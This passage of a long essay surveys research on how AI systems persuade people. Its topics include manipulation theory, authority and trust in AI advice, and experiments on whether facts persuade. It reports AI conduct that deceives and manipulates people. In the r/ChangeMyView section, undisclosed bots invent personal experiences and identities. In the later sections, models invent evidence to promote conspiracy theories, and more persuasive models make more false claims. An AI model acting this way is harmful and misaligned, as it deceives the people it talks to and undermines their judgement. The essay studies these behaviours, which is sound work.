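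Johnson's method changes the facts that an argument would rest on. Suppose an AI is right that a valley needs a wind farm, but two members of the village council oppose it. The AI finds out that one wants a bus service and the other wants the school roof mended, and it gets the developer to pay for both. The wind farm would now leave both members better off, which wasn't true before, so a short, sound argument is enough to persuade them. This partly solves the problem Hume raised, because the AI serves ends that people already have and doesn't need to give them new ones.

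Offering people benefits wouldn't work on everyone. Palestinians and Israeli settlers who held an issue sacred became angrier when researchers added a material benefit to a peace deal. An offer can also come close to a threat. If the AI arranges most of what people need, they may comply for fear of losing the next favour, as senators had reason to fear with Johnson. And each person might gain from their own bargain while the bargains together give the AI more power than any of them wanted it to have.

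Other writers in the same discussions thought this view was much too simple. They argued that lying about a benefit is often easier than providing one, and that people who ignore years of true information about diet will take up a fad because a celebrity did. They also argued that people don't join a cult because its leader has shown them how they would benefit. Charles Manson's followers seem to have changed what they wanted under the influence of drugs, isolation and attachment to him. Defenders of the view replied that these cases are famous because they are unusual, and that a liar who deals with the same people repeatedly eventually loses their trust.

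An AI might inspire attachment without meaning to. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) predicted that AI systems would become more persuasive as they became more like people and formed ongoing relationships with users. Some people do form such attachments. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The complaints show that these users valued the model's companionship, but not that they would have followed its advice on a serious decision, such as whether to have an operation. Cult leaders also tend to win intense devotion from only a small number of people, which would not help an AI much in a referendum, where it would need a majority.

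### Stories and borrowed values

Campaigners have tested two gentler methods on ordinary voters. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks a voter at the door for his opinion, listens without judging, and invites him to describe an experience of his own, such as a time when somebody treated him as an outsider. The canvasser also tells a personal story and encourages the voter to connect it to his own.

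David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in Miami for *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They had earlier found serious irregularities in a well-known study of canvassing, which *Science* then retracted, so the method still needed a reliable test. Canvassers visited 501 voters and talked with them for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least three months.

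Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) describes three more field experiments, in which canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that included an exchange of stories moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, while conversations with arguments but no such exchange had no detectable effect. If answers varied as widely as in the chatbot study where one standard deviation was about 27 points, that shift would be roughly two points. This is a small change, but the canvassers were strangers who came to the door, and the voters had agreed only to answer surveys.

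An AI could do the listening, and it would never get tired or lose its temper. It would have more trouble sharing personal stories as a canvasser does, because it has no life to draw them from. If it said that its sister had recovered well from the operation, it would be lying. But it could honestly pass on what happened to a real patient, or help the sceptic remember something from his own life.

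Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the listener holds, even if the speaker cares more about other values. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that American conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about equality. Liberals were more open to military spending when the argument presented the armed forces as a way for poor people to overcome disadvantage.

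These were survey experiments, but a similar approach has had some success in the field. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, describes a month-long online advertising campaign in parts of Missouri and Georgia. The advertisements featured people whom Republicans were likely to respect, such as a retired general, explaining why climate change mattered to them. Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, and that humans cause it, rose by several percentage points. Because the campaign combined familiar values with trusted messengers, we can't tell how much the values contributed.

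A reframed argument can be sound. There are often several good reasons for a policy, and an AI that picks the one whose premises the listener already accepts is following Aristotle's advice. The AI goes wrong if it uses premises it has no reason to believe, or if it tells patriots that a policy will strengthen the army and pacifists that the same policy will shrink it.

### Whether this still counts as doing without force

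If an AI charms a patient into having an operation, the patient has faced no threat, penalty or constraint. So under the definitions used here, an AI could manipulate the whole public without using force. But people who want to forbid an AI to use force presumably want humans to keep making the decisions, and manipulation can take decisions away from them less noticeably than force does.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. This explains why people feel used when they discover what was done to them. But a mother can manipulate her son into visiting by making him feel guilty, even if he sees exactly what she is doing. And a surgeon who hides her nerves from a patient influences him secretly, but most people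 wouldn't call that manipulation.

Other philosophers think that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This is true of subliminal images but not of most lies. A doctor who falsely tells her patient that he will be dead by Christmas without the operation needs him to reason well from a false premise. A calm voice does affect people without giving them a reason, but it is usually harmless.

Michael Klenk (2022) offers a third account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. He thinks manipulators choose a method because it works, and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. This account fits AI well, since a company can train a system to maximise agreement without anybody intending to deceive anyone. Oddly, though, if such a system used a sound argument because sound arguments scored well, it might count as manipulating people even though it gave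 them good reasons.

Reasoned persuasion seems safe by comparison, and McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind because an AI gave good arguments. But he cites other philosophers who worry that reasons can also put pressure on people, because we can't always separate the power of an argument from the power of whoever makes it. For example, a new employee whose manager explains why it makes sense to work on Sunday would probably agree even if the explanation were poor.

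McKenna's own main worry is about the public as a whole. People depend on each other to supply arguments on different sides of a question. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI, and they could produce enormous numbers of arguments for their preferred side. A voter who hears a thousand arguments for a policy and three against it may misjudge the balance even if all 1,003 are good. Rules might not end the dispute either. Suppose a health agency uses chatbots to raise the vaccination rate above the 95% it needs, and the chatbots give only reasons that the agency believes. A person who thinks the vaccine is dangerous will still see this as propaganda, because he and the agency disagree about which reasons are true.

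The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions, as Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Far Did They Go?* The ban applies only if the influence causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it doesn't protect people's judgement from manipulation that does them no such harm. An AI that tricked a man into a heart operation he badly needed might therefore stay within the law.

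### The bots on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich gave these theories a test case between November 2024 and March 2025. They secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts posted 1,532 comments, and nobody who replied knew they were talking to an AI.

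For each post, AI models wrote sixteen possible replies. Another AI judged which was most persuasive, and the account posted that reply after a random delay. In some cases, the system first guessed the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts and tailored the reply to those guesses. The researchers had told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications.

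The researchers informed the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers withdrew their draft paper, in which they had claimed that the AI changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. Other researchers never reviewed that claim, so it deserves little weight. Deltas are also a rough measure, because users award them in public and some of those users may have been bots.

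Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed the tactics in the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93% |
| Appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
| Conceded or agreed with something | 73% |
| Claimed personal experience | 65% |
| Referred to an identity, such as the other person's age or politics | 46% |
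| Used vivid cases as evidence of how common something is | 44% |
| Claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession | 43% |
| Suppressed or dismissed evidence on the other side | 24% |

A language model assigned these labels. Two people checked 400 of the labels for faulty reasoning and agreed with about 95% of them. However, their earlier comments on the same examples had helped improve the model's instructions, so the model may be less accurate on the rest. Some categories are also loose. A comment could count as referring to an identity because it mentioned teenagers or American tourists, which is hardly exploiting anyone's profile.

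The claims of personal experience are harder to excuse. An AI has never worked in a hospital or survived an assault, so if the labels are right, about two-thirds of the comments included a claim it could not truthfully make. Any argument that used such a claim as a premise was unsound. Jaidka and Ahmed compare this with earlier studies of the forum, in which most human counter-arguments appealed to neither authority nor experience. They didn't compare the AI with people in the same discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

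If manipulation means hidden influence, all the comments are suspect, because the accounts concealed that they were AI and, in some cases, that they had studied the user's past. If it means bypassing reason, many of the comments seem less manipulative, since they gave reasons that people could inspect and reject. A user who changed his mind about public transport because an account correctly described the Russian railways has learned something true, whoever wrote it. Under Klenk's definition, the whole method is manipulative, because the system picked replies for their expected effect and nothing in it checked whether they were true. Hackenburg and colleagues also left people unsure whether they were talking to an AI, but their participants had agreed to be in a study.

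The case shows what an AI may do when its makers reward persuasion and remove the restraints, but not that the false stories were what persuaded people. The released data don't identify which model or method produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether comments with invented experiences earned more deltas than those without. The users had also gone to the forum to have their opinions challenged, so most of them already met Socrates' first condition, which many sceptics of an AI's advice would not.

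## The view that compliance rests on trust and authority, not argument

On this view, people follow most good advice by deciding whom to trust and leaving the argument to those who understand it. A patient who agrees to a heart operation, for example, has seldom read the trials behind the recommendation. His doctor gave him some reasons, but he would probably have signed the same form if she had given him different ones. Whether people follow an AI's advice would then depend mostly on whether they trust it, and little on how good its arguments are.

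According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, while a practical authority gives them reasons to act. People can obey a practical authority while disagreeing with it. For example, a driver may keep to a 55 mph limit even if she is sure that 65 would be safe. If an AI had this kind of authority, people might comply even if its arguments didn't convince them.

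### Fair procedures and obedience

The best-known evidence that people obey decisions they dislike comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*. In 1984, interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked what people thought of the police and courts, how any recent dealings with either had gone, and how closely they obeyed the law. Tyler concluded that people obey mainly because they regard the authorities as legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment.

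Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe legitimacy as a sense of obligation to obey, together with trust and confidence in the authorities. According to Tyler, people grant it largely to authorities that let them tell their side, apply the same rules to everyone and treat them with respect. A man who loses his case may therefore pay the fine without much resentment if the judge listened to him. *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* describes two surveys of New Yorkers in which fair procedures mattered more than other possible sources of legitimacy, such as how well the police fight crime and how evenly they distribute their services.

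Fear of punishment seems to explain rather little about why people obey the law. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler cites a review in which people's estimates of their chance of getting caught and punished accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use. In a later summary, Tyler (2015) says more cautiously that legitimacy shapes compliance "as well as or better than" the risk of punishment.

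Critics accept that people who think the police are fair are more likely to obey the law, but doubt that the first causes the second. People who rarely break the law mostly meet the police when they report a burglary or ask for directions, so being law-abiding may be why they think the police are fair. Someone whose parents taught him to respect authority may both obey the law and give the police the benefit of the doubt. The Chicago interviewers also relied on what people admitted over the telephone. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep reviewed studies published since they first raised this criticism in 2017, and still saw little evidence that training police to act more fairly would make people more law-abiding. Tyler has largely accepted that policing lacks the necessary experiments, though he thinks experiments in other fields support his theory.

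If Tyler is right, an AI might win compliance by listening to objections and showing that it gives everyone the same advice in the same circumstances. But *The Limits of Procedural Justice* points out that tactics that help police gain compliance need moral scrutiny as well as testing. An AI could listen courteously to every sceptic without ever considering a change to its advice, and people might still comply more readily because they felt heard. Laws also carry penalties, even if most people seldom think about them, so obedience to law is an imperfect guide to how people would treat an adviser with no power to penalise them.

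### When following beats judging for oneself

Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that following someone's recommendation without judging the reasons can be justified. According to his normal justification thesis, a person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons he already has by following her directives than by weighing those reasons himself. For example, a patient already has a reason to want ten more years of life. If he is more likely to get them by doing what his doctor tells him than by working out the best treatment himself, he should do what she tells him.

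Raz adds that the directive should replace the patient's own weighing of the reasons it covers. In an invented example, a patient faces 100 yes-or-no decisions about his health. He would get 70 right alone, an AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 decisions, and the AI will be right on about 27 of those. If he always follows the AI, he gets 90 right. If he overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets 80 right. To beat 90, he has to be right more than half the times he overrules it.

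Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials, and they overrode it in 30.5%. About two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but they were right at most 64% of the time, even assuming that every override of wrong advice led to the right answer. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

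An AI with a good record could therefore pass Raz's test for many people on many questions. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) lists some practical conditions that Raz adds, including that people can tell what an authority directs without weighing the reasons again. An AI meets this condition if it tells a patient to have the operation, but not if it lists twelve considerations and leaves him to balance them, however good the list is.

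The AI's authority would also vary with the person and the decision. A cardiologist who knows more than the AI about her own condition has no reason of this kind to obey it. Raz also excludes matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a present for a parent, even though a friend might choose a better one. A patient's choice between two good summers at home and ten years of clinics may be another example. If so, the AI could advise him about survival rates but would have no authority over what he does with the time he has left.

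Stephen Darwall objects that a financial adviser might pass Raz's test, because her client would make more money by following her instructions, yet have no standing to demand that he obey or to hold him to account if he doesn't. Raz replies that someone can have a duty to follow directives without owing it to the person who issues them. He could also say that the adviser's instructions apply only if her client wants to make money. The objection matters little for an AI that only gives advice, because it can leave people free to refuse and it may still be sensible for them to do as it recommends.

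Thomas Christiano adapts a well-known philosophical example into a more troubling case. The Nazis ask George, who hates them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so incompetent that production will be slower under him than under anyone else. By following their orders he serves his own reasons better than he otherwise could, so by Raz's test the Nazis have authority over him, which seems absurd. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and must accept responsibility for its power over others. If he is right, people need grounds to trust whoever controls an AI, even if its directives produce good results.

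### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor gets her right to operate mainly from her patient's consent. Few people have ever consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis.

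Estlund bases his position on the requirement that any justification for authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified view can still be mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, that wouldn't entitle a government to force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it. Some views are disqualified and carry no weight, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. Estlund leaves the full list of such views open.

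Much then depends on which of the AI's sceptics hold qualified views. Sceptics seem to qualify if they doubt the AI because a company with its own interests trained it, even if the AI is honest. They don't qualify if they reject its advice because the advice would help people of another race. As long as some objectors qualify, being right doesn't give the AI the authority to require anything of the public.

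Estlund thinks truth matters too. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could toss a coin instead of holding an election, since a coin toss gives nobody more influence than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free a convict he believes is innocent. But it binds them partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, through evidence and cross-examination. He thinks democracy is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified views, though an expert might be more accurate.

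In an article quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, against the charge that he wrongly infers a right to power from expertise. He argues only that ignorant and irrational voters are not entitled to power over everybody else. This is a strong reply, because an electorate also imposes its decisions on people who never agreed to them. However, somebody would have to decide which voters are too ignorant, and people could reasonably reject whoever made that decision.

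*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's requirement blocks only some kinds of expert rule, and might allow a system that gives better-informed citizens extra votes. Another answer draws on Estlund's own suggestion that a refusal can be void because it is wrong to refuse, just as consent can be void because it was given under threat. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* doubts that this could establish authority, but argues that if it did, it would bind people to the procedures that best solve the moral problems at stake, which need not be democratic. During an epidemic, an AI's supporters might say that sceptics have no right to refuse its guidance, but they would still face people who reject the procedure on qualified grounds.

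*Authority and Expertise* seems to offer the most useful test for an AI. It argues that an expert's authority makes sense only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and fails if obeying her exposes them to very similar problems. An AI may fail this test, because a patient who can't judge treatments may be equally unable to judge which AI to obey, or to notice when it has begun to give bad advice.

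People can still voluntarily follow an AI that only advises. But *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that an AI may gain informal authority simply because people think it more competent than they are. If most of a country did whatever one AI suggested, that AI would have enormous power that nobody had voted to give it. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that good ends are not enough to justify power that people exercise through AI, because it also matters who exercises it and how.

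### How people take advice from machines

Early research on advice from computers produced two findings that seemed to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Most of this research used simple advice, such as a number or a yes-or-no recommendation, so it couldn't show how people respond to an AI that can hold a conversation.

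Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, the AI was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

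| Fifth question | Participants learned the correct answers | Adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right | If it had been right half the time | If it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| The one they were surest of, and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| The one they were surest of, and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

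People adjusted their trust to the AI's record only if they learned the correct answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row did about as well as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could easily be chance). Even after learning the correct answers, 61% of people who were unsure followed an AI that had misled them in every previous conversation.

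A good record can also mislead people. In the third row, participants were on average 95% sure of the correct answer, and the AI argued for the wrong one. Two-thirds of those who had watched it get four questions right gave up the correct answer.

The same experiment tested whether trust works without argument. Some participants saw only a message from the AI stating which answer was correct, with no conversation. Among those who learned the correct answers, 6% changed their answer after the message if the AI had always been wrong, and 25% did if it had always been right. So people sometimes deferred to the AI's record alone, but much less often than the 67% who changed their answer after a conversation with an AI that had also always been right. This counts against the strongest form of the view, on which the argument hardly matters. It doesn't show that people followed the argument, since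 a fluent explanation may persuade someone who hasn't checked it.

Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. The AI got participants to accept its answer in 83% of conversations, and the humans did so in 65%. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been right only half the time. A perfect record made no clear difference to how often the human advisers persuaded people.

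People may follow an AI even when they could admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

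Paying 10 cents for each right answer and taking 10 cents for each wrong one made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately. But in the experiment with the clearest reminders about the money, people with access to the AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Their trust was understandable, since an AI that knows a great deal about films might be expected to know this too, but it was misplaced in this case, and they had no way to find that out.

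Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). The habit that leads people to follow a bad adviser also leads them to follow a good one, so an AI that gives only good advice would benefit from it. But these experiments used trivia and puzzles, on which few people have a position to defend, so we can learn little from them about people who already distrust the AI or belong to a group that opposes it.

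### Earning trust from people who withhold it

This view's main difficulty is that it explains compliance best among people who need no persuading. Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI was high from the first conversation and that people mostly lost it when they saw mistakes. They had expected participants to distrust the AI until it proved itself. In one comparison, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the result was weaker with a different baseline. These findings don't show that a good record can win over someone who begins by refusing to listen.

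A sceptic also has less chance to see the record. If he refuses the operation, he never finds out whether it would have helped him. He can look at other patients, but they may have been healthier, and a bad outcome might be due to the surgeon. With political advice, it may take decades to find out whether it was right, or it may never be clear. The sceptic is then in the same position as participants who got no feedback and couldn't tell a reliable AI from one that was always wrong.

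Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, makes a similar point against Raz. Raz's theory requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it, and she argues that they often can't. An AI could pass Raz's test while a sceptic had no good reason to think so. It would then be reasonable for the sceptic to refuse directives that would in fact serve him well.

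Habit could get round this problem. A person who starts by asking the AI for recipes and directions may go on to ask about his heart without deciding that it deserves his trust. Quigley thinks people do better with a habit of obeying legitimate law, which they can break when something seems wrong, than with Raz's policy of setting their own reasons aside. But a habit is useful only if people notice when to break it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Jones and colleagues' participants were also poor at telling whether an adviser had made honest mistakes or was trying to mislead them. So if a whole country follows an AI out of habit, this shows that the AI has been convenient and that nobody has caught it in a serious error, but not that its advice is good.

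An AI could also work through someone the patient already trusts, for example by persuading his cardiologist. She would then have to judge the AI, which she may be able to do for heart operations but not for economic policy. For a public decision, sceptics might accept a citizens' jury that they had helped to choose and that heard the AI's critics as well as the AI. The AI would still have to convince the jurors, but the sceptics would be complying with the jury rather than with the AI, much as Tyler thinks people accept a court's decision when the hearing was fair.

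## Whether facts do the persuading, and whether true ones do it better

When an AI changes a sceptic's mind, its evidence may have convinced him, or he may have responded to its friendly tone, its patience or the length of its replies. An AI that argues without facts should lose most of its effect if good evidence persuades people, but little if charm and framing do.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

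In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why AI conversations had weakened belief in conspiracy theories in their 2024 experiments. They ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, with 1,290 people, one group had much the same conversation as in 2024, in which GPT-4 argued against their theory. The researchers changed one thing for each of the other seven groups.

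| What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI tried to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers said beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| People rated a statement of their theory that left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
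| People rated their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI used no facts, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

The researchers changed the rating procedure for two groups because the original might have exaggerated the effect. The statement people rated often included their own evidence. Someone who rated "the government destroyed the towers, as the molten steel shows" might lower his rating because he had changed his mind about the steel, while still blaming the government. But belief fell at least as far when the statement left out such evidence.

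Only removing the facts made a clear difference. The AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the usual conversation.

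The first experiment had no control group, so belief might have fallen a little anyway. The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, included one. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points in the control group, who chatted about something unrelated. After the conversation about the theory, 23.1% of people crossed the midpoint, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If belief in the first experiment would also have fallen by 1.4 points without any argument, the AI itself lowered it by about 9.5 points with facts and 2.4 without them.

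A third group in the second experiment read a single message that answered their own reasons for believing, and couldn't reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, and 16.8% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. Rapport built over several exchanges therefore can't explain most of the result.

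The AI also persuaded people who, on the pessimistic view, should have resisted. Among those who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the control chat did, compared with 14.7 points for everyone else, though the difference between the groups could be chance. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement from friends and family, the effect was 7.3 points. This is some evidence against the idea that people can't give up a belief their friends share, but the participants were typing privately to a chatbot and didn't have to tell their friends what they had concluded.

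People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as people who hadn't. This is a problem for the hopeful view, unless those earlier arguments were too general to address the particular evidence these people relied on.

The experiments were too small to rule out modest contributions from anything other than facts. In the first, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the effect of the usual conversation. If friendliness added 3 points, they would probably have missed it. The researchers also removed only one feature at a time. If people respond to an adviser that seems either neutral or friendly, removing each trait in turn would make neither look important.

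The content of the AI's messages also supports the experiment's result, although this evidence is weaker because the strategies in them weren't randomly assigned. Another AI rated how much each opening message relied on various strategies. Belief fell further when the message used more evidence and rebuttal or cited more sources and experts, but not when it offered more rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. People who had changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic addressing their own claims had persuaded them. Many of the others complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, or that they didn't trust it to be objective.

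### What makes an AI more persuasive

Facts might matter less in ordinary politics than with conspiracy theories, which make claims that facts can contradict. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

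Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for ten times as much computing power in training. But two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers thought were the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive and used it to choose from at least a dozen drafts at each turn. This added 2.3 points for the openly available models they tried it on.

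Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. In some conversations the AI had information about how strongly the person felt and why, and in others it also used details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one. The comparison didn't test whether answering a person's own doubts helps, because even an AI with no profile could respond to whatever the person typed.

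The researchers gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. It moved people by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, which had worked for human campaigners and were among the most promising alternatives to argument, did worse than the simple instruction, though these methods may be poorly suited to typed conversation with an AI.

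Research on voters in three countries supports the view that facts do the persuading. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that the chatbots relied on relevant facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. According to Costello and colleagues, the chatbots in Canada and Poland became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

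### More claims, and more false ones

To study why information helped, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. An instruction that led the AI to make one more claim per conversation typically moved people about 0.3 points further. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all combinations of model, training and instructions.

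They also used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

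Taking 10 and 25 as the totals, the AI went from about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones to about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate, which is roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination they could have built would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

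This would put an honest AI at a disadvantage if the falsehoods were what persuaded people. They may only be a by-product of making so many claims, since an AI that has to produce 25 facts about parking charges may run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. More usefully, they found no sign across all the conditions that false claims gave an extra advantage after accounting for the total number of claims.

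False claims may still work as well as true ones. In the later contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average claim count with the persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation between groups, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen groups are too few to conclude much from that difference, and the researchers didn't assign claim counts at random. But if people had discounted false claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to explain more of the variation than the total did.

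Listeners also seemed almost unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at just 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This isn't very surprising, as few people can check a figure for hospital waiting times during a 14-minute conversation.

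Falsehoods can also be spread unevenly between the sides of a dispute. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, AI models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right.

### When AI argues for a conspiracy theory

A direct way to test whether truth has an advantage is to have the same AI argue both sides. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for it or against it. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side. An automated check found that 91% of the theories were false and 2% were true.

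| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was free to lie, and so could always invent a fact that fit its case, truth had no consistent advantage in changing average belief. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After ordinary GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, that estimate rose to 99%. In the first two experiments, people also thought the AI gave stronger arguments and more new information when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against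 one.

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes that the better argument will win because it is better. If an AI can shift a listener's opinion equally far in either direction, the listener learns little from the fact that it has shifted. An honest AI with good advice may also have to compete with dishonest ones.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for the theory made many people a little more suspicious, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give up the theory almost entirely. Part of this may be because people started at 55 on average, so they had slightly more room to fall than to rise. But the newer models produced the same difference in large changes.

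Corrections also worked. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it might have misled them, and a second AI went through the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft trails ended at 10%. Outside an experiment, though, people misled by a dishonest AI wouldn't usually get an admission and a point-by-point correction minutes later.

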